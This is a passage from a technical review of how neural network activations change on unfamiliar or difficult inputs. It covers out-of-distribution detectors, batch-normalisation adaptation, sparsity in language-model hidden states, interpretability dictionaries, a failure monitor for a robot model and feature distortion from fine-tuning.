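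Sun and colleagues also calculated why a ceiling should affect unfamiliar images more. They treat a unit's activation as a normally distributed number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. The ceiling then lowers the unit's average activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi(a) - (c-\mu)\bigl[1 - \Phi(a)\bigr], \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. For μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.04 if σ is 0.5 and 0.20 if σ is 1. If the distribution also has a longer upper tail, as unfamiliar images seemed to produce, the reduction grows further, to 0.48 with one of the amounts of skew they consider. The calculation takes the wider spread and the skew as given, so it doesn't explain where they come from.

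### The role of batch normalisation

Sun and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as one source. These layers, which are common in convolutional networks, rescale each unit's value z using a mean and variance collected during training:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On familiar data, the fraction has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose a unit had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, but foreign images give it a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The fraction then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the next layer receives much larger numbers than it did in training.

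To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues recalculated the means and variances from a batch of unfamiliar images. The units' averages became nearly uniform, as they were on ImageNet. The AUROC for telling iNaturalist images from ImageNet ones rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for clipping. This method is not a realistic detector, because it requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may come from normalising the two groups of images differently.

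Mismatched statistics can't be the whole cause, because networks without batch normalisation had similar problems. Sun and colleagues tested one network with group normalisation, which calculates its statistics within each image, and one with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations. Both had more erratic activations on unfamiliar images. Clipping lowered average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation.

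Clipping works less well with a vision transformer. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on two networks trained on ImageNet. On iNaturalist images, ReAct had an AUROC of 96.3% with ResNet-50 but 86.1% with the transformer. A method based on distances between features did better with the transformer (96.0%) than with ResNet-50 (63.7%). The activation pattern that ReAct relies on may therefore be weaker or different in transformers.

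### Familiar units that stay quiet

A simpler detector uses only the largest logit and treats an image as new if that logit is low. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this works because a new object lacks familiar features, so the network doesn't need a unit that responds to novelty. If the network has units for beaks, snouts and fur, a picture of a teapot will activate few of them, and every class will get a low logit.

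The researchers who proposed the hypothesis trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, about ten of the final features had an activation above 1 for an image from those classes, compared with about six for an image from the other four. In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in photographs of known classes to find the units that responded to it. Weaker activation of such units accounted for nearly all of the variation in the largest logit among images of new classes. This fits the shrinking features described in the previous section.

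If the hypothesis is right, a detector will confuse partly hidden familiar objects with new ones. Suppose something covers the snout of the toy classifier's dog, so that the inputs are (1, 0, 0). The features fall from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0), and the largest logit falls from 3 to 2. A detector with a cut-off of 2.5 would flag the dog as a new kind of animal. The network would also misclassify it as a cat, with 58% confidence. In the researchers' test, blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC for telling known classes from new ones from 0.671 to 0.540.

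The opposite error is also possible. In a photograph of a dog next to a fox, the dog alone could keep the largest logit high, and the detector would miss the fox. New objects that closely resemble a known class, like the handwritten letters in the previous section, can also be mistaken for members of it. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Missing features are therefore a useful sign of novelty mainly when the new object looks unlike everything in the training data.

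### Units that fire for the wrong reason

An activation can have a normal size and still indicate the wrong class. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that finds the images that activate a unit most strongly, separately for familiar and shifted data. Users can compare the two sets to see what the unit responds to.

Sarkar and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour, trained a small network, and then swapped the colours between digits. One unit responded most strongly to green zeros in training. After the swap, it responded to other digits that were now green, and its highest activation was still 91% of its training maximum. Another colour-sensitive unit reached 83.5% of its maximum, while a unit that responded to a digit's shape reached only 71.3%. The units that had learned the colour shortcut stayed closer to their usual strength, so a ceiling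 on activations would not distinguish them from the shape unit.

Some units in the same network also became less active. When Sarkar and colleagues used entirely new colours instead of swapping the old ones, the highest activation of a unit sensitive to dark yellow fell to 23.4% of its training level. It reached 83.6% in a test that included dark yellow.

Misfiring was also recognisable in larger networks, though the examples were less tidy. A ResNet-18 classified a bottle cap in a painted style as a honeycomb. The most active unit for that picture responded mostly to honeycombs in ordinary photographs, and it reached 65% of its highest training activation. The network also classified a sketch of brain coral as wool, and the units most active on the sketch normally responded to wool. A convolutional vision transformer labelled an electric locomotive as a passenger car, and a unit that normally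 responded to passenger cars reached 91.3% of its maximum activation.

These cases are easy to understand, but they are weak evidence about causes. The features determine the logits, so a network that predicts "wool" will usually have some active units that raise the wool logit. Sarkar and colleagues compared and displayed activations but did not alter the units to see whether the prediction changed. It would also take more than a few of the images that activate the unit most strongly to show that it responds to woolly texture in general.

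They propose two scores that make the comparison less dependent on human judgement. To calculate the novelty score, one takes a unit's highest average activation for any class in the familiar data and subtracts its highest average in the shifted data, keeping only positive results. The spurious score measures whether the unit still prefers the same classes:

$$1 - \bigl|\rho(\text{average activation per class, familiar};\ \text{average activation per class, shifted})\bigr|$$

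where ρ is the rank correlation. Swapping the digits' colours gave low novelty and high spurious scores, as one would expect if the units still responded to colour. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, sketches gave medium novelty and high spurious scores, while painted images gave higher novelty and slightly lower spurious scores. The absolute value creates a blind spot, because a unit whose preferences exactly reversed would have a correlation of −1 and a spurious score of zero.

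Misfiring doesn't seem to explain every loss of accuracy. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where accuracy was about 10% lower, Sarkar and colleagues found little novelty, and units mostly preferred the same classes as before. But they found many mislabelled and difficult pictures in the set.

### Strong units and short feature vectors

Unfamiliar images make some units fire too strongly but also tend to produce smaller features. Both can happen because the length of a feature vector depends on all its units. For example, if a familiar image gives 10 of 100 units an activation of 3 and the other 90 an activation of 0.3, its feature vector has a length of 9.9. If an unfamiliar image gives two units an activation of 5 and the other 98 an activation of 0.3, its largest activation is higher, but its feature vector has a length of only 7.7.

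We can only infer whether this happens in real networks, because the evidence for strong units and the evidence for shrinking features come mostly from different networks and images and measure different things. Sun and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over a whole dataset, while the length of a feature vector describes a single image.

The averages may also exaggerate how unusual the individual activations are. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3 when an image contains petals and 0 otherwise. If one in a hundred training photographs shows a flower, the unit's average activation is 0.03. On a new collection that contains only flowers, its average is 3, although its response to each flower is the same as in training. ImageNet covers a thousand classes, so a narrower collection could produce uneven averages simply because it contains fewer kinds of images. Clipping could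 still help by limiting the unit's contribution, but the unit's average would be abnormal rather than its response to any single image.

### An activation's effect on the output

The same activation can also have different consequences in different images, depending on what the other units do. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a gradient that measures how it affects the network's departure from equal probabilities for all classes. For the last hidden layer, with K classes and w_ki the weight from unit i to class k, this gives

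$$s_i = h_i \sum_k w_{ki}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The toy classifier's first hidden unit has an activation of 2 for both the plain dog and the dog in the ordinary raincoat, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. But s₁ is 0.73 for the plain dog, where the unit supports the network's answer, and −2.88 for the dog in the raincoat, where it opposes the answer "chicken".

Neuron activation coverage, the measure that gives the paper its name, records how common such values were in training. After a sigmoid function has squeezed s_i into the range from 0 to 1, the unit's coverage is

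$$\frac{\min(\kappa_i(s_i),\, r)}{r}$$

where κ_i is the density of training images at that value and r is the density that counts as full coverage. If r is 1, a density of 0.3 gives a coverage of 0.3, and any density above 1 gives full coverage. The detector averages this over all units and flags images with low averages. Unlike a ceiling, it can register a value that is unusually low as well as one that is unusually high.

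In a test with ImageNet and iNaturalist, Liu and colleagues got an FPR95 of 16.58% when they based coverage on the combined measure, compared with 35.72% for activations alone and 33.57% for gradients alone. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method's average FPR95 was 40.14%, against 54.20% for ReAct, but it did worse than ReAct on scene photographs, at 73.57% against 55.30%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether networks whose units covered a wider range of values in training were more accurate on new kinds of images. They saved versions of each network at intervals during training and ranked them by coverage. For a vision transformer, coverage had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on shifted data, compared with 0.30 for accuracy on held-out familiar data. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.49. Choosing a version by coverage instead of familiar accuracy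 improved accuracy on shifted data by 1.1 points for the vision transformer and 0.2 points for ResNet-50, so coverage was only slightly more useful for predicting errors than an ordinary accuracy test.

A more recent study also found activations alone to be a poor guide. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiply each activation by each weight that carries it to the next layer. They count a connection as significant if the product is large relative to the total input of the receiving unit, then record how often each connection is significant for each class. If a connection is significant for a share p of dog pictures and a share q of cat pictures, it adds

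$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the separation between the two classes. Shares of 90% and 10% add 1.76, and equal shares add nothing. The table shows the average separation between classes in the last layer. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Network | Untrained, ImageNet | Trained, ImageNet | Trained, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
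| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

An Inception-v3 that had memorised randomly shuffled labels scored only 0.012 on ImageNet, close to the untrained network. A measure based only on distances between activations instead showed greater separation between classes in an untrained ResNet-50 (21.1) than in a trained one (13.7), and greater separation after training on shuffled labels than on correct ones.

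When Khaitan and Banerjee multiplied activations by weights and averaged the products without first deciding which were significant, the measure again failed to consistently distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. The lower separation on ImageNet-R fits the idea that shifted images activate less distinctive combinations of connections. But ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the experiment doesn't show that restoring the separation would restore accuracy.

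### Correcting activations to recover accuracy

Clipping alters activations directly, and it shows that large activations make unfamiliar images harder to tell from familiar ones. It can't show that large activations cause wrong answers, because Sun and colleagues tested it on images for which the network had no correct answer. Recalculating batch-normalisation statistics on corrupted photographs is a better test, because a blurred photograph of a dog still has "dog" as its correct label.

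Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They replaced the batch normalization means and variances from training with ones calculated from unlabelled images with the same corruption, and left the weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% when they estimated the statistics from about 32 images.

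With few images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the old ones. For n new images, the corrected mean is

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. N sets how much the training statistics count. With N = 16, a single corrupted image gets a weight of 1/17, and even this reduced the errors. Without the training statistics, the method needed about eight images before it did better than no correction.

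This is good evidence that mis-scaled activations cause some of the errors. The corrupted images still contained usable features, and rescaling the activations was enough for the later layers to use them. Schneider and colleagues say that differences in the mean and variance of the features can explain most of the lost accuracy, but their headline result supports a smaller share. The same kind of network is right on about 76% of undistorted photographs, so corruption lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the correction recovered 11.5 of them. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable, because heavy blur or noise destroys detail.

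The correction works best when all the images have changed in the same way, as these accuracies for ResNet-50 show:

| Test images | Training statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed together | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| ObjectNet, another collection of photographs | 21.8% | 24.0% |

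Rescaling the activations brought no improvement on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and the network still misclassified more than 99% of ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 classifies no better than chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is which features the network learned to use. In this section's terms, the units fire for the wrong reason, which rescaling can't fix.

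Batch normalisation itself does not cause the sensitivity to corruption. Schneider and colleagues scored networks by their errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network with a score of 100, so lower scores are better. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 72.4. With batch normalisation, it scored 76.7 uncorrected and 62.2 corrected. They interpret this to mean that networks without batch normalisation have the same mismatch spread through their weights, where it is harder to correct. Very large-scale pretraining seemed to remove the mismatch. For a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the correction changed the score only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it raised the score from 45.7 to 47.3.

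Later work found more situations in which new statistics help little or do harm. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reported that a batch of 64 images is enough when there is one kind of shift but gives poor estimates when several are mixed. Larger batches helped, but less than adapting to each corruption separately. In cell microscopy, *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) found that methods of this type became much less accurate and more erratic with batches as small as eight images.

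Recalculating the normalisation statistics can also introduce errors when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the training data contains equal numbers of each. The unit's mean and standard deviation are both 1, so normalisation gives +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. If 90% of the new photographs show dogs, the mean becomes 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.6. With these new statistics, a dog's value becomes +0.33 and a cat's becomes −3, even though the unit still responds to dogs and cats as it did in training.

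*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) may show this effect in classifiers transferred between three collections of rice-leaf photographs. New statistics made ResNet-50 worse in all six transfers, lowering its F1 score by an average of 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, with every class weighted equally. The F1 scores of two smaller networks changed by −0.060 and +0.013. Across the 18 combinations of network and transfer, the harm tended to be greater where the class proportions differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The study is small, and the collections also differed in lighting, background and camera, so the class mix may not be the only reason.

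The method is also limited to networks that store training statistics. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) points out that it doesn't suit networks with layer normalisation, which have no such statistics to replace.

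## Activations of language models on difficult and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have found several regular patterns in how a language model's activations change when a question is hard or a text is unfamiliar. The evidence that any of these patterns causes mistakes is much weaker than the evidence that they exist.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and updates the lists layer by layer. After the final layer, the list for the last token of the prompt determines the logits for the next token. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that this list, which they call the last hidden state, becomes sparser as tasks get harder, meaning that a few of the numbers account for more of the total activation.

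Their main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the total squared activation that comes from the largest k% of the numbers:

$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here T_k(h) is the set of coordinates with the largest absolute values. For the hidden state (3, −1, 1, 1), the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the top-25% energy is 9/12, or 75%. For (2, −2, 2, 0), it is 4/12, or 33%, even though this state contains a zero. Multiplying every number in a state by the same factor doesn't change its top-k energy.

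Jin and colleagues made tasks harder in four ways, mostly using the Qwen2.5 family of open models:

| Kind of difficulty | What made the task harder | Change in the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Maths problems from five difficulty levels (MATH-500) | Correlation with level above 0.89 in size on three measures of sparsity |
| Answer options | 5 or 10 extra wrong options besides the original 10 | Sparser with each addition, in nearly all of 14 subjects |
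| Conflicting knowledge | A passage that contradicts what the model has learned | Top-5% energy higher by about 0.06 |
| Context length | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background for the same question | Sparser in the final layers, with little change in the middle ones |

### Averages and single problems

The MATH-500 correlations use only five difficulty levels, so by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.99.

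Averaging also makes the trend look stronger than it is for single problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger collection of maths problems, the correlation between a problem's difficulty and its top-10% energy was 0.13 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion. Difficulty therefore accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation. If the trend is linear and single problems have a correlation of r, averaging n problems at each level gives a correlation of roughly

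$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}$$

With r = 0.27 and n = 100, this is 0.94. The strong and weak correlations are therefore compatible, but top-k energy would be a poor guide to whether a single question is hard. Jin and colleagues found the trend in a sample of 10,000 problems with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷, so it is not a fluke, but such a small p-value does not show that the trend is large.

The correlation also depends on the layer. In the eighth layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was −0.09 instead of 0.27. The model predicts the next token directly from the last hidden state, so the sparsity of that state could partly reflect which tokens the model will assign high probability.

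Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values on at least half of all inputs, and found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models. In most of the models, these coordinates raised the logits of common tokens such as "the" and "in". When the researchers set all 38 of these coordinates in Qwen-14B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles fell from 49.9% to 32.2%, and it predicted a wider variety of tokens. Setting 38 random coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

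Suppose one such coordinate always has the value 3. On a familiar input, the other coordinates might add specific evidence, giving (3, 2, 2, 2) and a top-25% energy of 43%. On a hard input, they might add less, giving (3, 1, 1, 1) and 75%. The state would become sparser because the model had less to add to its default preference for common words, much as the networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments drifted towards the best constant guess. This is only a conjecture, and it can't apply to all eight models, because the extreme coordinates had almost no effect on accuracy in two of them. One could test it by checking whether the same few coordinates account for the higher top-25% energy on hard inputs.

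### Does practice make representations denser?

Jin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model spreads its activation over more coordinates as it masters a pattern. To study this, they trained Transformers from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and some facts follow from others by rules. For example, if Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's sister is Carla, then Carla is Ann's aunt. Given an entity and a relation, the model predicts the other entity.

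The test questions covered facts from the training data (easy), unseen facts that follow from long rules (medium) and unseen facts that follow from short rules (hard). After 2,500 training steps, the largest network, with 1.34 billion parameters, correctly answered 81% of the easy questions, 63% of the medium ones and 38% of the hard ones. Its top-5% energy rose from easy to hard, as predicted, but only by half a percentage point (29.6%, 29.8% and 30.1%). The smaller networks showed no clear trend.

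The change over time was larger. On training examples, the largest network's top-5% energy rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near chance to above 60%. The energy then fell back to 27.8% by step 5,000, and accuracy settled at around 75%. Jin and colleagues call the first phase feature selection, in which the network amplifies a few useful features, and the second consolidation, in which it spreads the information more widely. The network ended up almost exactly as dense as it was before training, so density alone does not show that a network has learned a task well.

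Their mathematical account of the two phases doesn't match the experiment well. It follows the average absolute activation N, which early in training satisfies

$$\frac{dN}{dt} \le -\lambda\,(N - \varepsilon) + B$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay, ε is a small constant and B limits all other influences. When N is large enough, weight decay must shrink it. Later, examples that the network still gets wrong can push N up again. But Jin and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay. With λ = 0, the inequality says only that N can't grow faster than B, so it no longer predicts a first phase.

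N also measures size rather than concentration. Halving every number in (3, −1, 1, 1) lowers N from 1.5 to 0.75 but leaves the top-25% energy at 75%.

### Difficulty is not distribution shift

The paper's title is about shift, but the abstract of its September 2026 version is about difficulty, which is a different property. A famous competition problem may appear on thousands of web pages and still be too hard for a model to solve. A simple sum written out in a rare language is unfamiliar but may be easy. If hard problems count as "far from the training data" merely because they are hard, the claim that shift causes sparsity has not been tested.

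Difficulty and unfamiliarity are easy to confuse in the questions about artificial facts. The medium and hard questions were both about facts missing from the training data. The hard ones relied on shorter rules, and Jin and colleagues explain that they were harder because several answers often fitted the same question. The extra sparsity on the hard questions may therefore come from ambiguity rather than greater unfamiliarity.

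Another of their experiments comes closer to testing distribution shift. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model the same question, what colour mangoes are on the inside, after different openings. Top-5% energy was 57% after a true sentence about bananas, 60% after a false one and 76% after the single word "Promotion". The strange opening may have contributed to the higher figure, but that prompt was also shorter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would compare questions that a model answers equally well but that differ in how often similar text appeared in training.

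### Rotation of the main directions

A hidden state can also change direction without becoming sparser. For example, a state that moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3) still has 90% of its energy in one coordinate, but that coordinate is now the second instead of the first.

Researchers can measure such changes over a whole collection of text with the second-moment matrix M, which is the average of hhᵀ over all the hidden states h. M has one row and one column for each activation. Each entry is the average product of two activations, so it is large when both tend to be large with the same sign. The diagonal entries are the average squares of the individual activations. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions with the most activation energy, meaning the largest average squared activation.

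Suppose familiar text produces the states (3, 1) and (3, −1) equally often, and unfamiliar text produces (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The two matrices are

$$M_{\text{familiar}} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{unfamiliar}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The main direction has rotated by 90 degrees. A summary that kept only the old main direction would capture 90% of the energy on familiar text and 10% on unfamiliar text.

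This matters for feature dictionaries, which researchers use to interpret hidden states. A dictionary is a large set of learned directions, and a sum of a few of them approximates each hidden state. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the 64 main directions of such dictionaries with the 64 main directions of the model's activations. Its measure of mismatch, Δ, is 0 if the two sets span the same space and about 11.3 if they have nothing in common. The table shows the mismatch for transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate the output of part of a layer from its input.

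| Text | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Newer web pages | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Financial filings | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Prompts designed to induce false answers | 10.0 | 10.5 |

The mismatch barely increased on newer web pages but rose by 35% to 69% under the other two shifts. For sparse autoencoders, another common type of dictionary, the mismatch was already above 9.7 on familiar text and rose by at most 12%.

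Lim and colleagues also proved how much the mismatch costs. If one keeps only the dictionary's main directions, the average squared error exceeds the smallest possible error by an amount between

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest energies of any direction in the new data, and γ is the difference in energy between the weakest direction kept and the strongest one left out. In the example with two activations, Δ² is 2 and both limits equal 8. This is correct, because the old direction misses an energy of 9 and the best direction would miss only 1.

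A smaller error doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation. To test faithfulness, Lim and colleagues removed a dictionary's most active features and measured how far the model's preferred logit fell. GPT-2's transcoder scored 1.02 on newer web pages and 1.03 on financial filings, even though the mismatch was much greater on the filings. On the prompts designed to induce false answers, rotating the dictionary to remove the mismatch entirely lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the individual directions to the new activations.

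Rotation therefore partly explains why dictionaries fail on unfamiliar text. But these experiments measure errors in the dictionary's description of the model, and the model may still answer correctly when its dictionary fits badly.

### Signs of coming failure in a robot controller

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for activations that precede mistakes by OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In 100 simulated attempts at five tasks, the model succeeded 57 times with normal images and 17 times when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

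A logistic regression was fitted to activations recorded from one layer at each step, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Among the failed attempts with the rectangle, its AUROC for telling these steps from others was 0.97. Another method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image, did no better than chance.

Mahato and Ren describe their result as "retrospective separability", not prediction. The fitting and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the regression's output may have reflected familiar situations, progress through the task or image degradation. Automatic rules set the time of each failure, and nobody checked them by hand. When the camera image shifted instead, the AUROC fell to 0.69.

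The monitor also warned often, averaging 3.3 warnings per attempt on the same normal images used to set its threshold. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 attempts with normal images failed. Oddly, none of the 100 attempts with altered colours failed, so this shift could not be used to test the monitor.

### Changing the activations

A pattern that accompanies errors may be their cause, their consequence or a side effect of something else. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the errors change. According to Mahato and Ren, a convincing test in their case would need to show that changing the pattern alters actions and outcomes in the predicted direction on new tasks, and that random changes of the same size do not have the same effect.

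One way to test whether sparsity causes errors would be to make the last hidden state less sparse on hard problems and see whether accuracy rises. Jin and colleagues instead used sparsity to choose worked examples for the prompt, picking ones that were about as sparse as the question. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing way of choosing examples. The difference is seven problems out of 500, and it doesn't show that sparsity causes errors.

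The causal evidence is better for signals of unfamiliarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found some directions in Gemma 2 2B that were active almost only on names the model could correctly answer questions about, and others that were active almost only on names it couldn't. Adding the "unknown" direction to the model's hidden states made it refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

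These directions help determine whether a model answers, which is different from whether its answer is right. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal just before it answered questions it had been getting wrong. Most answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words worked equally well. Pushing the hidden state the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction controls how the answer opens rather than what the model knows.

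Other interventions have improved accuracy. *HACK* (2025) shifted hidden states towards those that accompany factual answers. This corrected many more errors when the model had the relevant knowledge than when it lacked it.

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear probes to predict how hard people find competition maths problems. The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 on single problems. They then shifted the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model along the probe's direction. Shifting towards "easier" raised accuracy on MATH-500, and shifting towards "harder" mostly lowered it.

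Pushing the model towards "easier" also made it write shorter answers with more code, and in one example stopped it from repeating a single word until it ran out of space. These changes may have improved accuracy, rather than the model treating the problems as easier. The best probes used middle layers, where Jin and colleagues found little or no link between difficulty and sparsity. The direction that changed accuracy is therefore probably a different signal from the sparsity of the last hidden state.

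## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Full fine-tuning usually beats linear probing on new examples of the kind it trained on, but it can do much worse when the data distribution shifts. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared the two on ten distribution shifts, using networks that already had good features from pretraining. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on in-distribution data and 59.3% on shifted data, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Letting the network change its features therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points on in-distribution data and lowered it by about 7 on shifted data.

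They also tried linear probing first, then fine-tuning the whole network, starting from the probed output layer. This gave the highest accuracy on both kinds of data, at 85.7% and 68.9%. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of the shifted datasets.

| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| 17 animal categories, new subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
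| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals. Only part of the 24-point gap in the last row is due to the shift, since linear probing was also more accurate on familiar sketches (89.4% against 84.5%), possibly because that training set was small.

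Fine-tuned networks still benefited from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues report that a network trained from scratch scored only 58.2% on the new animal subtypes.

### A network with two directions

A very small network shows how fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which it multiplies by an output weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced b = (1, 1), so the feature is perfect and the network only needs to learn v = 2. In the fine-tuning data, however, x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is always 0.

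Linear probing changes only v. It learns v = 2 from the first direction, and this value is also correct for the second direction, which is absent from the training data.

Full fine-tuning can change v, b₁ and b₂. With squared error, the loss is (vb₁ − 2)², and gradient descent with infinitely small steps changes the weights at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2b_1(vb_1 - 2), \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2v(vb_1 - 2), \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

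Multiplying the first rate by v gives the same result as multiplying the second by b₁. This means that v² and b₁² always change by the same amount, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value. If v starts at 0, that value is −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 2, so

$$v^2(v^2 + 1) = 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx 1.25, \quad b_1 \approx 1.60$$

The network is now right on the first direction, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but on the second it outputs 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 instead of 2. b₂ hasn't changed since pretraining. The error arises because both directions share the output weight v, which has adapted to the larger b₁.

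Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 without reaching 2. If v starts at 3, it ends at about 2.91, and the output on the second direction is too large instead of too small. If v starts at 2, as it does after linear probing, the loss is already zero, so nothing changes.

The same thing happens with more inputs and features. Let X contain one training input per row, Y the correct outputs, B the feature weights and v the output weights. The gradient for the features is

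$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, and gradient updates don't change the features along u. Features can change only along directions that the training inputs span, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with two layers, squared error and infinitely small training steps. The inputs have d dimensions and the network computes k features from them. The training inputs span m dimensions, with m smaller than d − k, so they miss many directions, and the shifted data include the missing ones. The correct output follows the same linear rule everywhere, and the pretrained features are within a distance ε of the ideal ones. At every moment of fine-tuning, the expected squared error on the shifted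 data then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right)$$

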